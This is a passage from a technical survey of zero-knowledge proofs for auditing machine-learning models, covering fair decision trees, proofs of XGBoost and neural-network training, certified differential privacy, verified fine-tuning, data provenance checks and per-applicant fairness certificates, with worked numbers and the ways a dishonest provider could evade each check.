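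Two minutes compares well with earlier proofs about trees. Melissaris and colleagues report that the 2020 proof of a secret tree's accuracy took about 250 seconds for a tree with 1,029 nodes, tested on 5,000 cases.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also extended the method to ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees. One kind, the random forest, trains each tree on a random selection of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions. If the lender made the random selections alone, it could keep redrawing them until it got a forest it liked. Xing and colleagues report that Confidential-PROFITT handles this with coin-flipping, a protocol in which both sides contribute to the random numbers and neither can control the result.

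### Do fair splits make a fair tree?

Confidential-PROFITT assumes that if every split reveals little about sex, the tree as a whole will treat women and men alike. The evidence for this is experimental, and a few calculations show that the bound on each split guarantees little by itself.

A bound of 0.05 on the gain is much looser than a limit of five percentage points on the gap between the groups' approval rates. For two equal groups and a tree with a single split that approves half of all customers, the gain on sex is half the square of the gap. A bound of 0.05 therefore permits a gap of about 32 points. Keeping the gap within five points requires a bound of 0.00125.

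Splits that are each within the bound of 0.05 can also combine to produce a large gap in approval rates. For example, with 100 men and 100 women, the first split could send 65 men and 35 women to the left and the others to the right, with a gain of 0.045. A second split, on the left, approves 55 men and 20 women, and a third, on the right, approves 15 men and 10 women, each with a gain of about 0.042. The tree then approves 70 men and 30 women, a gap of 40 points. A single split with the same result would have a gain of 0.08, and the algorithm would reject it.

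The gap has a worst-case limit, at least for the training records. Each level of the tree can add at most the bound *B* to the total gain on sex, so for two equal groups and a tree of *k* levels the gap cannot exceed √(2*kB*). With five levels and a bound of 0.05, the limit is 71 percentage points. Guaranteeing a gap of at most five points would require a bound of 0.00025, which is hardly usable because, in a node of 625 customers, half of them women, more than half of all splits unrelated to sex would exceed that bound by chance.

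The bound is even weaker when one group is small. Suppose a node contains 50 women and 950 men, and a split refuses every woman and half of the men. The gap in refusal rates is 50 percentage points, but the gain is only 0.0045, less than a tenth of the bound. There are so few women that moving all of them barely changes the make-up of either child. The parties therefore have to account for the size of the smaller group when they choose the bound.

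An ensemble can approve men and women at different rates even if each of its trees approves them at the same rate. Suppose three trees each approve exactly two-thirds of the men and two-thirds of the women, with splits that reveal nothing about sex. If all three trees approve the same men, but each woman is approved by exactly two trees, a majority vote approves two-thirds of the men and all of the women, a gap of 33 percentage points.

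Honest training is unlikely to produce such cases, since an ordinary algorithm chooses splits to predict repayment, not to maximize the total gap. The experiments are good evidence about a lender that uses the algorithm as intended, but weaker evidence about a dishonest one, because the proof works for any tree within the bound, however the lender produced it.

Besides checking the splits, the regulator can calculate the gap in approval rates between women and men in the training records from each leaf's decision and the numbers of women and men there. The proof already contains those counts. Luck and colleagues note that Confidential-PROFITT verifies both the fairness guarantee and the conditions at the tree's internal nodes. Those conditions rule out some trees that would pass a test of approval rates. For example, the bound forbids a tree from first separating men from women, even if it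 then applies a stricter rule to women with high incomes and a more lenient one to women with low incomes so that the overall rates match.

Extending the proof from the training records to future applicants is harder. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margins for an audit set, requires the lender to fix the model before anyone draws the sample. Here the algorithm built the tree from the same records that the proof uses. With thousands of possible splits, it will find some that look balanced in those records by luck. In a doctoral thesis on fair and interpretable models, Ferry starts from the empirical observation that fairness often does not generalise well. The proof also assumes that the lender commits to its real training data.

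Luck and colleagues think that running the same proof on fresh records from the auditor may fix both weaknesses. They have not shown this, because both the overall gap and the conditions at the inner nodes would have to carry over to the population. Some inner nodes may receive few people. If an auditor sends 10,000 applicants through a tree five levels deep, the 16 nodes on the last level of questions receive 625 each on average.

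*FARE* (Jovanović et al., 2023) uses a fair tree to provide a statistical guarantee. The tree replaces each person's data with a much coarser description, and the method then calculates a high-confidence upper limit on the unfairness of any model trained on those descriptions. This limit covers how a model treats new people, which the split bounds of Confidential-PROFITT do not. However, *FARE* does not address how to keep the data secret from an auditor.

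### A certificate that anyone can check

With the VOLE proof, each regulator or customer must go through the exchange with the lender separately. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* (2024) removes this requirement. The lender sends one message, a compact certificate that anyone can use to check the tree.

The certificate takes longer to produce than the earlier fairness proofs for trees, but the parties exchange less data. This is worthwhile if many people will check the same tree. If a single regulator examines a lender that retrains its tree every week, the faster interactive proof may suit both better. Letting more people check the proof does not strengthen the inference that the tree will treat future applicants fairly, which depends on the data and the predicate.

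### Proving how an XGBoost model was trained

Many lenders and fraud teams use models larger than a single tree. XGBoost, a popular program for data in tables, builds a model from dozens or hundreds of small trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Melissaris and colleagues produced the first zero-knowledge proof that a provider trained such a model correctly on committed data. The proof shows that *h* = *T*(*D*), where *T* is the XGBoost training procedure, but not that the model is fair.

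XGBoost begins with the same score for everyone, based on the overall repayment rate. If 80 per cent of customers repaid, it first predicts a 0.8 probability of repayment for each customer, which is too low by 0.2 for those who repaid and too high by 0.8 for those who defaulted. The first tree groups customers with similar errors, and each leaf shifts its customers' scores to reduce those errors. The next tree does the same for the errors that remain. Rerunning this training inside a proof would be slow, partly because each tree depends on the scores from all the previous ones.

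The provider already has the finished model, so it first runs every record through every tree and writes down which leaf the record reaches and its score after each tree. The proof then checks each tree separately, starting from the leaves. It adds up the errors at each leaf and combines these totals up to the root, which gives every node its totals without sorting the records. It uses the totals to check that each split was the best available and that each leaf shifts the scores by the right amount. Because all the scores are written down in advance, the checks on different trees can run at the same time.

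The shape of a tree can reveal information, and the earlier proof of training for ordinary trees did not hide that shape. ZKBoost hides it by padding every tree to full size with dummy questions that send everyone the same way.

Melissaris and colleagues also found a way to cheat that they consider relevant to zero-knowledge systems for machine learning in general. Because the arithmetic works modulo a prime, a number that grows too large starts again from zero. For example, dividing 7 by 2 should give 3 with a remainder of 1. To prove a division, the provider shows that the result times 2, plus the remainder, equals 7. But if the prime is 101, then 54 × 2 = 108 also counts as 7, so a dishonest provider could "prove" that the result is 54 with a remainder of 0. The same trick can reverse a comparison, which could let a provider include a split that was not the best. ZKBoost therefore checks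 that every intermediate value stays within its proper range.

The arithmetic used in the proof also requires some changes to XGBoost. Standard XGBoost turns scores into probabilities with a smooth curve, which ZKBoost replaces with a straight line between −2 and 2. At a score of 2, the line gives a probability of 1, while the curve gives 0.88. The modified version's accuracy still stayed within 1 per cent of the original's on all the datasets tested. The certificate applies only to a model trained with the modified version, so a lender has to deploy that model.

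The table gives the costs for 100 trees, each five levels deep, on a single processor thread.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Time on a local network | Time over a long-distance link | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 30 | 19 minutes | 32 minutes | 52 GB |
| Default Credit | 30,001 | 23 | 22 minutes | 38 minutes | 61 GB |
| Covertype | 50,000 | 54 | 53 minutes | 93 minutes | 154 GB |

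The credit dataset has more than fifty times as many records as the cancer dataset, yet the proof takes only three minutes longer on a local network. Most of the computation goes into comparing possible splits, and the number of splits depends on the features and the trees. Doubling the number of trees doubles the time. The proof needs less than one gigabyte of memory, but it requires exchanging 61 gigabytes of data, which few regulators would want to do with every lender they supervise.

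Like Confidential-PROFITT, ZKBoost is interactive, which makes it faster but prevents the public from checking its proofs. For a random forest of 64 trees and 262,144 records, a simplified version of ZKBoost took 26 minutes on a local network, while Sparrow, a 2024 system whose proofs anyone can check, took 155 minutes. Melissaris and colleagues suggest a non-interactive version of ZKBoost as future work and expect it to be slower.

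The training procedure uses no random numbers, which prevents another form of cheating. When training is random, a provider that chooses the randomness can retrain until the model has some property it wants, then truthfully prove that this model came from the stated procedure. Confidential-DPproof, a system for proving that training was private, prevents this by generating the random seed in a way that the provider cannot bias.

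*Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a second proof for this type of model. It covers predictions as well as training, for clients who rely on an outside provider for both.

A lender could in principle combine the two approaches to prove that an XGBoost model is fair. The training procedure would choose the best split among those within the bound on the sensitive attribute, and the proof would count women and men at each node as well as the errors. The result would have the same weakness as the three voting trees, because XGBoost adds up the outputs of its trees and small differences between the groups can accumulate. Testing the finished model on an audit set avoids this problem. It is probably also quicker, since Masserova and colleagues needed 42 seconds for 100 somewhat shallower trees.

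## Proving facts about training data and the training process

Suppose the lender replaces its trees with a neural network, and the regulator forbids training on the records of customers who withdrew their consent. The lender must check a committed file of records against the list of those customers. It also needs a *proof of training*, which shows that the committed model was produced from that file by a stated procedure. ZKBoost provides such a proof for XGBoost, but neural networks are trained differently.

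Training a network usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. Each step runs a batch of records through the network, measures the errors, and works backwards to calculate the *gradient*, which gives the change in the error if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* × *g*ₜ

Here *w*ₜ stands for the weights before step *t*, *g*ₜ for the gradient and *η* for the learning rate, a small number such as 0.01.

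The provider commits to the data, the starting weights and the weights after every training step. For each step, it proves that the batch came from the committed data and that applying the update rule to the previous committed weights produces the next ones. Together, these proofs link the starting weights to the finished model, and the auditor sees only the commitments and proofs.

With the chain in place, the two sides can agree on constraints such as these:

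- *No banned or copyrighted records.* The provider proves that no record in the file is on a list, or too similar to a protected work.
- *Only licensed sources.* Each committed record includes a label for its source and licence, and the provider proves that every label is on an approved list.
- *A stated mix of data.* The provider counts the records of each kind and proves that the counts are within agreed limits.
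- *A stated level of privacy.* The provider proves that the training procedure limited the influence of each record.

The first practical proofs of training handled only simple models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the training of logistic regression, which predicts a yes or no from a weighted sum of a record's features. Kaizen extended proofs of training to deep neural networks in 2024. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier, so a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that Kaizen also left out the softmax, the function that normally turns a classifier's scores into probabilities.

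### Proving a level of privacy

A trained model can leak its data. From its predictions alone, an outsider can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. *Differential privacy* limits this leakage. A training procedure *T* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *O* of possible models,

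Pr(*T*(*D*) is in *O*) ≤ e^*ε* × Pr(*T*(*D*′) is in *O*) + *δ*

A smaller *ε* means more privacy. If *ε* is 0.55 and *δ* is 0.00001, replacing one customer's record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most 1.73 times its original value, plus 0.00001.

An auditor cannot confirm a provider's differential privacy claim by attacking the finished model. A successful attack establishes a minimum for the leakage, but a failed one does not rule out a better attack. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, cite a case in which the best attack demonstrated an *ε* of 1.6 for a model whose theoretical limit was 8. Their system lets the provider prove that it followed a private training procedure with agreed settings. The auditor then calculates *ε* from those settings with a public formula.

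The procedure is a modified version of ordinary training. At each step, the provider does the following and proves that it did so correctly:

1. *Sampling.* It takes a random batch of records. An outsider cannot know which records a step used, which itself gives some privacy.
2. *Clipping.* It calculates a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that exceed an agreed length *C*. If *C* is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
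3. *Noise.* It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number to the total for each weight. These numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σC*, where *σ* is an agreed noise multiplier.
4. *Update.* It divides the noisy total by the batch size and uses the result as the gradient in the usual formula.

Clipping limits how far one customer's record can push the weights, and the noise hides a push of that size.

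The noise also makes the model less accurate, so a provider has an incentive to choose small random numbers or retrain until the model turns out well. The auditor shouldn't choose the numbers either, because an auditor who knew the noise could subtract it and learn about the data. In Confidential-DPproof, the provider and auditor therefore generate the random numbers together. The provider commits to a random string *k*. The auditor replies with its own random string *r* and signs a hash of the commitment and *r*. The seed for all the randomness is *s* = *k* ⊕ *r*, which has a 1 wherever *k* and *r* differ. If *k* is 1011 and *r* is 0110, then *s* is 1101.

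The provider could not steer the result because it fixed *k* before it saw *r*. The auditor does not know the seed because it never learns *k*. Inside the proof, the provider shows that it used this seed and that the auditor's signature is valid. It expands the seed into numbers *u*₁ and *u*₂ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and turns each pair into normally distributed noise with the formula √(−2 ln *u*₁) × cos(2π*u*₂). The auditor should count the seeds it signs, because a provider that could request a new one after every disappointing run could choose its randomness.

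Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After about 4 hours, the model classified 80 per cent of the test images correctly, with a certified *ε* of 0.18. After 25 hours it reached 88 per cent with an *ε* of 0.28, and after 100 hours 91 per cent with an *ε* of 0.55. *ε* rises because each training step reveals a little more about the data. The full run had only 225 steps, so each took about 27 minutes.

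The proof covered the private training of a logistic regression, not of a deep network. The researchers first extracted features from each photograph using a network that others could have trained on public, unlabelled pictures, then fitted the regression to those features. They chose this design partly because it gives better accuracy at a given level of privacy than training a complex network privately. The privacy guarantee covers the CIFAR-10 photographs but not the public pictures, so it would not protect any of those that turned out to be private.

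The formula for *ε* also assumes that every record has an independent chance of entering each batch, whereas the implementation shuffles the records once and cuts the list into batches. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that this shortcut is common and that proving the correct kind of sampling would add almost no overhead. An auditor should insist on that proof, because otherwise the certified *ε* applies to a slightly different procedure from the one the provider ran.

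### ZkAudit

Confidential-DPproof lets an auditor ask one question, which both sides must agree on before training. ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, keeps the proof of training separate from the auditor's questions, so the auditor can ask new ones later.

In the first stage, the provider publishes a commitment to each training example. A public source of random bits then sets the order of the examples in training, so the provider cannot choose an order that would bias the model. The provider starts training from random weights or a public model, and publishes a proof for each batch and a commitment to the final weights. In the second stage, an auditor can send any function *F* of the data and the weights. The provider calculates the answer and publishes it with a proof that it used the same data and weights as in the first stage. The provider can refuse a function that would reveal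 too much, such as one that returns the training data.

Rounding causes more trouble in training than in prediction because the changes to the weights are so small. With a scale factor of 1,000, a change of 0.0006 becomes 0.6. A system that always rounds down turns this into 0, so the weight doesn't change. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this raised a small network's top-five accuracy (the share of images for which its five best guesses included the right answer) from 59 to 70 per cent. ZkAudit also allows larger scale factors, but proofs then take longer to produce. Proving one training step on one image took 48 seconds with a factor of 4,096 and 328 seconds with a factor of 32,768. With the larger factor, accuracy on three image datasets was within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training.

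Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built and timed the proofs for single training steps. For whole training runs, they trained the models using the proof's arithmetic and estimated what the proofs would cost on rented computers. The cheapest run whose accuracy came within 1 per cent of ordinary training would cost an estimated $282 to prove. They then priced four kinds of audit.

| Audit | What the provider proves | Data | Cost |
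|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Where an item ranks among the others in a recommender system | Film ratings | $0.42 to within five percentage points, $10.59 to within one |
| Copyright | No training image is too similar to a protected one | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
| Demographics | Summary figures on the groups in the training data | The same photographs | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How the recommendations change if the provider trains with different inputs or settings | Film ratings | $8,456 |

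The censorship audit takes little computation because it needs only a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, 600 items give 90 per cent confidence for the looser margin, and 14,979 give the same confidence for the tighter one. The counterfactual audit takes a lot of computation because it requires two proven training runs. The copyright audit has to examine every training image, at about 10 cents each, so at that rate a billion images would cost over $100 million. It compares features that a program extracts from each image, and the parties have to decide how similar two sets of features may be before one image counts as a copy of the other.

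ZkAudit keeps the model's weights secret but reveals its architecture. It does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates training examples to make the model misbehave.

### Fine-tuning language models under a data policy

Companies often fine-tune an existing language model, meaning they train it further on their own data. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, or 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can add the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Training then changes only 65,536 numbers for that layer. This makes the updates easier to prove, but the proof still has to cover the whole model's computation on each training text.

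In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a proof of one such fine-tuning step and published the code. They tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using a single text per step. Generating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds on one graphics processor, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The auditor could check the result in under four seconds. They timed only single steps, not a complete run, but at these speeds one pass over 10,000 texts would take about a month for the smallest model and three months for the slowest.

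Their proof shows that the provider calculated the update correctly but does not restrict which texts it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds a data policy. Before training, the provider publishes a hash of a manifest that lists the permitted sources and licences, the code that prepared the data, the training settings and a quota for each kind of text. It commits to the training data with a *Merkle tree*. To build the tree, it hashes each record together with its source and licence, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. To show that a record belongs to a set of 200,000, the provider needs only 18 other hashes, those beside the record's path to the root.

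At each step, the provider proves that the texts in the batch belong to the tree and satisfy the manifest, without revealing which texts it chose. Running totals enforce the quotas. In one experiment, each pass over the data could include at most 600 medical texts and 900 financial ones, so a proof of a pass with 601 medical texts would fail.

Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final proof that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Their times per step are for batches of 64 texts, yet are several times lower than zkLoRA's times for one text. The figures are hard to compare because Akgül and colleagues don't name the language model or the proof software in describing their experiments, beyond "a modern SNARK/STARK stack". A model much smaller than zkLoRA's could account for the difference. Until someone reproduces the result, zkLoRA's figures are the safer guide to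 how long proofs take for models with billions of weights.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model, so they prove test results instead. The provider commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the provider proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. Because the proof does not cover training, the proving time does not depend on the length of the training run, but the proof also cannot show that the training data met a constraint. If the model predicts a passage unusually well, it may have memorised the passage, but poor predictions do not prove that the provider left the passage out of the training data.

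### Checking for another party's records

A manifest sets out what the provider may use, but outsiders sometimes want to know whether the provider used records that belong to someone else. Sharma's master's thesis at Delft, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026), considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a credit model on stolen customer records. To prove the theft, the bank would ordinarily have to show the records to an auditor, and doing so may itself breach European data protection law.

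Sharma's protocol involves a bank, a company that trains a model, and an auditor. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its customer records. The company publishes a commitment to its training data and later proves that it trained the model on that data. The auditor can then check whether each training record is in the bank's set using zero-knowledge sets, a construction that can prove whether an item is in a committed set without revealing the rest of the set. The auditor learns how much the two datasets overlap but sees no customer's details.

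Sharma built the protocol for linear and logistic regression and tested it on the Taiwanese credit card data that Confidential-PROFITT also used. Each training step took up to 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check. A membership check took 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes per record, or a little over two minutes and 600 megabytes for all 30,000 records. The protocol identified every record from the bank and flagged none from elsewhere, whatever the proportions of the mixture.

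Those tests assumed an honest company, and the protocol does not yet stop a dishonest one. It commits to the training data column by column for the proof of training, and record by record for the comparison with the bank. Nothing proves that the two kinds of commitment contain the same data, so a company could train on stolen records and present harmless ones for the comparison. Sharma calls this the most urgent problem to solve. Even if it were solved, the protocol would catch only exact copies of the bank's records.

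### A proposal for the largest models

The most powerful AI models train for months on thousands of processors, and no existing proof of training can handle a run that large. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an earlier estimate that proving such a run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They propose a design that they expect to add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. Nobody has built it, and they estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. They also list 13 open problems.

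The provider saves work by proving only a few training steps. Before training, it commits to its data, starting weights and architecture. During training, it publishes hashes of the intermediate results at every step. The auditor picks steps at random, and the provider reruns them and proves that the results match the hashes. The estimate of 2 to 10 per cent covers the slower training, the hashing and the storage, but not generating the proofs.

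A provider could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened, so the auditor also installs devices that record hashes of the traffic between the provider's machines. The provider has to show that the committed procedure would have produced exactly this traffic.

Checking training by rerunning it requires the rerun to match the original results down to the last bit, and ordinary training does not produce such a match. Graphics processors round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Forcing a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. A fixed order also lets the proof check the calculation the hardware performed, whereas earlier systems prove a version in whole-number arithmetic.

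Random checks are good at detecting widespread cheating. If the provider deviated in 1 per cent of the steps, checking 100 steps would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing it, and checking 500 would have a chance of over 99 per cent. But if it inserted banned records in only ten steps out of a million, 100 checks would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding any. A rule about total computing, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see as the first use of their design, therefore suits random checking much better than a ban on particular records.

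### What happened before the commitment

Every proof of training begins with the provider committing to data that it has chosen. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the data are authentic and describes this as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. The paper does not consider attacks in which a provider forges its data or picks them freely.

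A lender could use this freedom, for example, to get around the ban on certain customers' records. It could train a first model on the banned records, use that model to label a set of permitted records, and commit to the permitted records with their new labels. The proof of training would be valid and the check against the list would pass, even though the final model had learned from the banned records.

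A lender that can choose secret starting weights can also cheat by training on banned records first, then proving only a short further run on permitted records. Random starting weights generated from a seed the lender cannot control prevent this. A public starting model also stops the lender from using its own weights, but whoever trained that model may have used any data. Fine-tuned language models usually start from such a model, so the proof covers only the last and smallest part of their training.

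A privacy certificate can fail in the same way if the lender copies one customer's record 50 times before committing to the data. Clipping limits the influence of each copy, but the copies add up, and the *ε* that applies to this customer rises from 0.55 to as much as 27.5, which gives practically no protection. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate covers only the committed data, and suggest also proving that the provider did not spread information from one record to others before the commitment.

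### Signed records from data sources

Someone other than the provider could vouch for the data. For example, a credit bureau could attach a digital signature to every file it supplies, a short string that only the bureau can produce and anyone can check. The predicate would then require every training record to have a valid signature from an approved source, and the lender would prove this without showing the records or the signatures. The lender could then no longer invent customers or change their details. If the bureau instead signed the Merkle root of the whole dataset, the lender also could not leave out records, provided that the proof of training covered the full dataset.

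Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, built part of a system for proving facts about a language model's training data. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of a dataset, which includes the dataset's root. The provider fine-tunes a model on the data and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature. The proof leaves out the training steps to stay fast. To try to tie the model to the data, the provider instead subtracts the original weights from the new ones, multiplies the differences by random-looking numbers derived from its commitments to the signed description, and proves that it added up the results correctly.

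This sum does not show that the model learned from the signed data. Suppose two weights changed by 0.2 and −0.1, and these changes are multiplied by 3 and 5. The sum is 0.1. If the provider had trained on different data and the weights had changed by 0.4 and 0.3, the sum would be 2.7, and the provider could prove that just as easily. Any weights can pass the check, although Namazi and colleagues intend it to guarantee that the data influenced the model. The proof does establish that the provider holds a dataset that the hospital signed.

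The proof by Akgül and colleagues covers each step of training, but the provider writes the licence labels, so a text with a false label passes. Publishers could fix this by signing each text together with its label. They would need to use a common signature format, and each would have to protect its signing key.

Even a complete system would depend on honest data sources. Allen and colleagues make this point about oracles, which are systems that prove which website a piece of data came from. If the website is wrong about the weather, so is the data. The problem is greater for a lender that trains on its own customers' repayment histories, because the lender is the source and would be signing its own data. An outside signature would have to come from someone with independent knowledge of the payments, such as the bank that processed them.

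## Proving that a finished neural network is fair

A lender that bought its neural network from a supplier, or trained it before any regulator asked for evidence, cannot prove how it was trained. The lender can still commit to the finished network and prove facts about it, either by testing it or by deriving a bound from its weights.

The lender tests the network by running it on an audit set and proving that the gap in approval rates is within the limit. The result is exact for the people in the audit set but has the usual sampling error for everyone else. The proof requires more computation as more people are tested, because it covers the network's whole calculation for each one.

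A bound is a mathematical limit on how differently the network could treat people whose data lie within a stated range. Calculating it doesn't require an audit set, so there is no sampling error, and the amount of computation depends mainly on the network. But the bound describes the worst case, which may be far from how the network treats real applicants.

### Running the network on an audit set

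South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, present a general tool for such tests. The tool converts a model from a standard file format into the additions and multiplications that a proof needs, and it works for regressions, random forests, neural networks and small language models. The conversion yields a large proving key, which the provider uses to generate proofs, and a small verification key, which everyone else uses to check them. For each audit example, the provider proves that a model whose weights have a given hash produced a given output.

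In its simplest form, the attestation that the provider publishes contains:

- the audit examples and the model's output for each,
- a proof for each output,
- the hash of the model's weights, which must be the same in every proof,
- the verification key.

Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the error rate or, with group labels, the gap in approval rates. They can also look for problems that the provider did not set out to measure. For example, if a company published an attestation to show the overall accuracy of its face recognition, outsiders could find out whether it worked better on white and male faces. But a competitor could also use the outputs to train a copy of the model.

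South and colleagues therefore also describe an attestation that hides the outputs. The provider creates one more proof, which checks all the others and calculates the agreed figure. The provider then publishes only that figure, the hash and the new proof. This takes extra computation, and someone has to write and inspect code for each new kind of figure.

The time per proof depends on how many operations the model performs, which is hard to judge from its number of weights. Proving one output of an image decoder with about a million weights took 142 seconds. A language model with a quarter as many weights took 46 minutes per token (a word or part of a word) and needed a 219-gigabyte proving key. A simple network with 3,600 weights took 0.3 seconds per output, so an audit of 10,000 loan applications would take about 50 minutes.

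Proving many examples together is much faster. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this as a baseline for its own method. All 45,222 records of the Adult census data were run through a network with about 21,000 weights, and a laptop produced the proof in 40 seconds. Testing is therefore practical for networks of this size, which a lender might plausibly use.

The proof system in South and colleagues' tool needs public parameters made from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Many people contributed in turn to the parameters the tool uses, which are safe as long as at least one contributor destroyed their share of the secret.

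### A certificate for each applicant

A test on an audit set provides little information about a particular woman whom the lender refused. FairProof, Yadav and colleagues' system, gives each applicant a certificate along with the decision. The certificate states a distance *ε* for which the network should meet their local fairness rule, which requires that everyone within *ε* of the applicant get the same decision, whatever their sex. A large *ε* means that even people with fairly different finances would get the same decision.

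FairProof works for networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For any applicant, each neuron is therefore either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the network's output is a weighted sum of the applicant's features. The neurons divide the space of possible applicants into regions with flat walls, and crossing a wall switches one neuron. The decision boundary, where the scores for approval and refusal are equal, is also made of flat pieces.

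To find *ε*, the lender searches outwards from the applicant:

1. It sets sex to one value, finds the region that contains the applicant, and lists the distance to each of the region's walls.
2. It takes the nearest wall on the list.
3. If that wall is part of the decision boundary, the search ends, and the distance to the wall is the result for this value of sex.
4. Otherwise, it crosses the wall, adds the walls of the next region to the list, and returns to step 2.

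The lender repeats the search for every other value of the sensitive feature and reports the smallest distance.

FairProof measures the distance to the infinite plane that contains a wall, which takes only simple arithmetic. Calculating the exact distance to the wall inside a proof would take much more computation, because a wall has edges. Suppose an applicant is at the point (0, 0) and a wall runs from (3, 1) to (5, 1). The nearest point of the wall is about 3.2 away, but the line containing the wall is only 1 away. This shortcut can therefore make the certificate understate how far the guarantee extends, but never overstate it.

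The lender does not repeat the whole search in the proof. It proves that:

- the first region contains the applicant and belongs to the committed network,
- it calculated each distance correctly,
- each new region shares the wall just crossed and differs from the last region in exactly one neuron,
- each wall it took was the nearest on the list,
- the last wall lies on the decision boundary and the earlier ones do not.

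It also proves that it reported the smallest result and that the committed network made the decision. The applicant learns the decision, *ε* and the number of walls in each search, which reveals a little about the network.

The published FairProof algorithm compares an applicant's distance to the nearest decision boundary for each value of the sensitive feature, but it omits a necessary check that the decisions are the same. Suppose a lender approves men who earn over $20,000 and women who earn over $60,000, and a woman who earns $40,000 applies. The nearest boundary is $20,000 away whether sex is set to "man" or "woman", so FairProof would report a distance of $20,000, even though she would be refused and a man with the same income would be approved. An auditor should also require a proof that the network gives the applicant the same decision for every value of the sensitive feature, which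 takes only one more run of the network per value.

Many lenders' models do not receive the applicant's sex. In that case, there is just one search, and the certificate shows only that small changes in the applicant's finances would not change the decision. The model could still treat women worse by using features that correlate with sex.

Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers and six to ten hidden neurons in total. On average, producing a certificate took 1.2 to 4.9 minutes, depending on the data and the network, and involved crossing 13 to 41 walls. Networks trained in a way known to encourage fairness received larger values of *ε* than networks that had overfitted their training data.

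The method cannot handle much larger networks, because each additional neuron can double the number of regions. Ten neurons allow at most 1,024 on/off patterns, 20 allow about a million, and 40 allow about a trillion. The lender has to find a point inside every region before deployment, and the search run for a single applicant may then cross many walls. Yadav and colleagues suggest certifying only the last layers of a large network. That would limit the computation, but similarity between applicants would then be measured by the network's internal values instead of their finances.

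### Straight-line bounds for larger networks

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves *local robustness* without searching through regions. A network is locally robust if it gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. PANDA builds on CROWN, an existing method that replaces each neuron's curve with two straight lines, one above and one below.

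Suppose the input *z* to a ReLU neuron can vary between −1 and 3. The output is 0 when *z* is negative and equals *z* otherwise. Over this range, the output is never above the straight line from 0 at −1 to 3 at 3, and never below the line *y* = *z*. CROWN starts with the permitted changes to the applicant's data, calculates the range of each neuron in the first layer, draws the two lines for each, and uses them to calculate the ranges in the next layer. It continues through the layers until it has an upper limit on how far the score for refusal could rise above the score for approval. If that limit is below zero, no permitted change can turn an approval into a refusal.

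The lines bound the neuron's output only loosely. When the input is 0, the real output is also 0, but the upper line gives 0.75. Errors like this can add up from layer to layer, so CROWN sometimes cannot confirm a guarantee that is true.

The provider runs CROWN outside the proof and then proves only that the results are correct. For an upper line over a ReLU neuron, checking the two ends of the range is enough. Some networks use smooth S-shaped curves instead of ReLU. The gap between such a curve and a straight line can be smallest only at the ends of the range or where the two have the same slope. The slopes match at no more than two points, so four checks are enough for the whole range.

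The work grows much more slowly with network size than in FairProof. Doubling the number of neurons in every layer makes CROWN take about eight times as long. For a network with 2.9 million weights that recognises handwritten digits, PANDA took just under 4 minutes per image with ReLU neurons and about 5.5 minutes with S-shaped ones. Checking a proof took 10 to 14 seconds.

Zhong and colleagues also ran FairProof on the same processors. On a network with ten hidden neurons, FairProof took 66 seconds and PANDA took 35, though FairProof's proof was much quicker to check. They then tried FairProof on a digit recogniser with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. The preparation took 32 minutes, but they had to write their own code for it because the original was never released, which could account for some of that time. Of the five certificates they attempted, four did not finish within an hour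 and one ran out of memory at 512 gigabytes.

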